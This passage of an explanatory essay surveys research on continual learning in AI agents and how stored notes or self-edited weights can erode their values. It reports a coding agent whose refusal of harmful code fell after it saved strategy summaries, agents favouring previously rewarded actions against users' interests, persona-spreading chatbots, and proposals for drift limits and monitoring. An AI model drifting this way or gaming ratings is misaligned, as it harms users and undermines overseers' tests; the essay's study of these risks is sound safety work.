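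Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* that deleting a note may not remove its influence, because the agent's software may have already combined it with others in a summary or turned it into a procedure. They propose that learning counts as controlled only if someone can find the update that caused a problem, stop it from influencing the agent, and reverse it. Few of the systems they surveyed allowed all three.

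Some weight changes can also be removed if they are stored separately from the original weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, started with models whose weights had been rounded to save space. If the allowed values near a weight are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a weight stored as 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 and still round to 0.5. Their method stores new facts in these small movements, which it keeps in a separate file. Subtracting the movements restores the released model exactly.

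However, many small movements can add up to a large change in behavior, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the results of safety tests on the released model still hold for the updated one.

Their method also faces the dilemma, since the model kept old facts but became worse at learning new ones. They taught an 8-billion-weight model six sets of facts, rehearsing the old sets and rounding the weights again after every second set. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8 percent of what it had first learned from each set, but its recall of newly taught sets fell from 76 to 38 percent in one run and from 82 to 45 percent in the other.

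### Notes can weaken values

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a large change in a coding agent's behavior without any change in its weights. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 percent with the summaries in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

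The same researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent had a history of good ratings for reassuring patients, so it suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism in agents that store their best-rated interactions and retrieve them in similar situations.

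In Shao and colleagues' experiments, models whose weights changed as they trained on problems they had set themselves also became less safe on every benchmark shown, and tracking two of them over 200 training steps revealed a gradual decline. The results don't show whether changing weights or keeping notes is worse, because the agents and tests differed. They do show that the values guiding an agent's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen.

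Ding and colleagues' survey suggests that notes can also harm skills. An agent may keep using an old procedure after circumstances change, and irrelevant memories can crowd out useful ones. In one study they cite, an agent that kept condensing its notes improved at first, then performed worse than an agent with no memory. Deleting old notes would reduce the clutter but might also remove a rule that matters only in a rare emergency.

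### Agents that edit their own weights

Two papers from November 2026 describe models that rewrite their own weights without gradient descent. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight Qwen model household tasks in a text simulation. The model often reasoned for so long that it reached its word limit before choosing an action, which wasted the step. During "nights", the researchers' term for the breaks between periods of work, it studied records of its practice tasks and looked inside its own network for the cause.

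The model found a direction in its internal signals that separated short replies from overlong ones, and wrote a few lines of code to change one block of weights along that direction. It then ran the edited and unedited versions on the same tasks. If an edit looked good, the software tested it again on 256 tasks the model had not been able to practice on, and the model decided whether to keep the edit.

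Over four nights, the model kept one edit, which raised its success rate on new tasks from 41.6 to 45.2 percent and reduced wasted steps from 45.9 to 39.5 percent. On the fourth night, another edit seemed to help in practice but not in the final test, so the model withdrew it.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and several of the same colleagues used a similar method for mathematics. The model could use a ready-made formula:

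new W = W − α × u × uᵀ × W

*Self-WSP* (2026) lets a model rewrite its own weights without gradients. Each edit changes how much a block of weights contributes along one direction in the model's internal signals. At a strength of 0.3, the block contributes 30 percent less along that direction and the same as before in every direction at right angles to it. One edit by a 27-billion-weight model raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. When a 9-billion-weight model edited itself at random, its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

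These edits are short, explicit and easy to reverse, so they share some of the advantages of notes. But the tests used to decide whether to keep them measured only task performance. The edited household agent acted in situations where the original kept asking what its instructions meant. Acting without asking helps when the task is to put away a mug, but the habit of asking might make an agent pause before doing something harmful. Kaplan found that even brief reasoning can protect a model's aligned answers, so an edit that reduces deliberation should also have to pass tests of values.

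### When safety tests go out of date

In a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan warned that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant may gradually learn to give in to anyone who pushes back. Its passing refusal test results from before release would then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody had attacked it.

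At present, developers can finish a model's training with lessons about values. The forum post argues that these lessons would no longer come last if models learned on the job, because the work would keep training them. It compares such a model to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. A company can choose training data that doesn't reward dishonesty, but it has much less control over what its customers reward.

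This problem also affects agents that learn from notes. Testers can reset such an agent to its original state, but they can't easily recreate months of memories in which each event led to the next. Shao and colleagues' coding agent would have passed a refusal test without its notes but failed with them.

### Reflection and shared memory

An agent might also revise its values by thinking about them. The forum post discusses "value systematization", the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. A person does this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. An agent might do it when honesty conflicts with helpfulness, when it faces a situation its instructions don't cover, or when its understanding of the world changes.

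Such a change could be an improvement, like the trainee's decision to mention only the faults that matter to customers. It could also turn a reasonable set of values into an extreme one. Until recently, a model's reflections usually disappeared at the end of a conversation. If an agent can save its conclusions, one unusual line of reasoning could affect everything it does later.

If many copies share a memory, the conclusion could spread to all of them. The post cites the researcher Alex Mallen, who argues that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread because agents with such values have a reason to pass them on. There is little direct evidence for this yet. The post's closest examples are chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts recreating the personas elsewhere. Tablan and colleagues showed that one model's notes can change how another performs, but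 those notes were about banking. People could see such a conclusion spreading in written notes, though notes are also easier to copy than weights.

### Monitoring a model that keeps learning

One proposal in the forum post is to give a learning model a little character training every day before it goes back to work. This is a form of interleaving, so, like replay, it protects only the values that someone thinks to include.

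The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that passed its tests, and testing it again if it goes further. It also suggests logging what the model learned and separating stable parts that support safety from parts that can change. A limit measured from the tested version could catch slow drift, but one based on average behavior would miss changes in rare situations.

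Pacchiardi and colleagues want to test how a model changes as it learns, as well as what it is like at the start. Testers would put the model through long simulated periods of use, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and dispositions. They would then use the results to forecast how released copies will develop, and developers could pause or reverse learning that was heading in a bad direction.

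Forecasting could be difficult, because small differences in early experience may have large effects. Suppose one copy of a customer service agent happens to offer an unrequested refund and gets a top rating. It saves the episode, offers more refunds and collects more good ratings. Another copy starts with a customer who wants an explanation, and learns to explain. A simulation that produced only the second history would miss the habit of giving unrequested refunds. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is unknown how often real systems behave like this, and recommend studying today's note-keeping agents first.

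### When values need correcting

Protecting values too firmly can also preserve mistaken ones. In the mid-twentieth century, many American doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An assistant that had adopted that view and could never revise it would still be deceiving patients today. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats "continual alignment" as a separate stage of training, partly because people's preferences and norms change.

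The two-weight learner shows how protection can hinder corrections. Suppose task A's correct answer turns out to be 0.8 instead of 1. With the full EWC penalty at λ = 9, retraining moves the answer only to 0.98, a tenth of the way. The penalty doesn't distinguish a correction from a harmful lesson, because both pull the answer away from its old value. Someone has to lower λ to make the correction, and anyone else who can do that could also install a worse value.

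Continual learning could make corrections easier. The forum post suggests that if a model misbehaves in a new situation, developers could quickly retrain it, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. But the authors are unsure whether methods that teach skills well will also teach values well. A fast correction also leaves less time to check for side effects.

An agent could instead report disagreements with its values without acting on them. According to the forum post, Anthropic says in its constitution that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document after genuine reflection. People could then examine the agent's reasons and, if they agreed, change its values in a new version. Meanwhile the agent could keep learning skills from notes, provided someone tested how those notes affected its conduct. This would be slower than letting the agent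 revise its own values, and a mistaken value would stay in use until the people responsible recognized the mistake.
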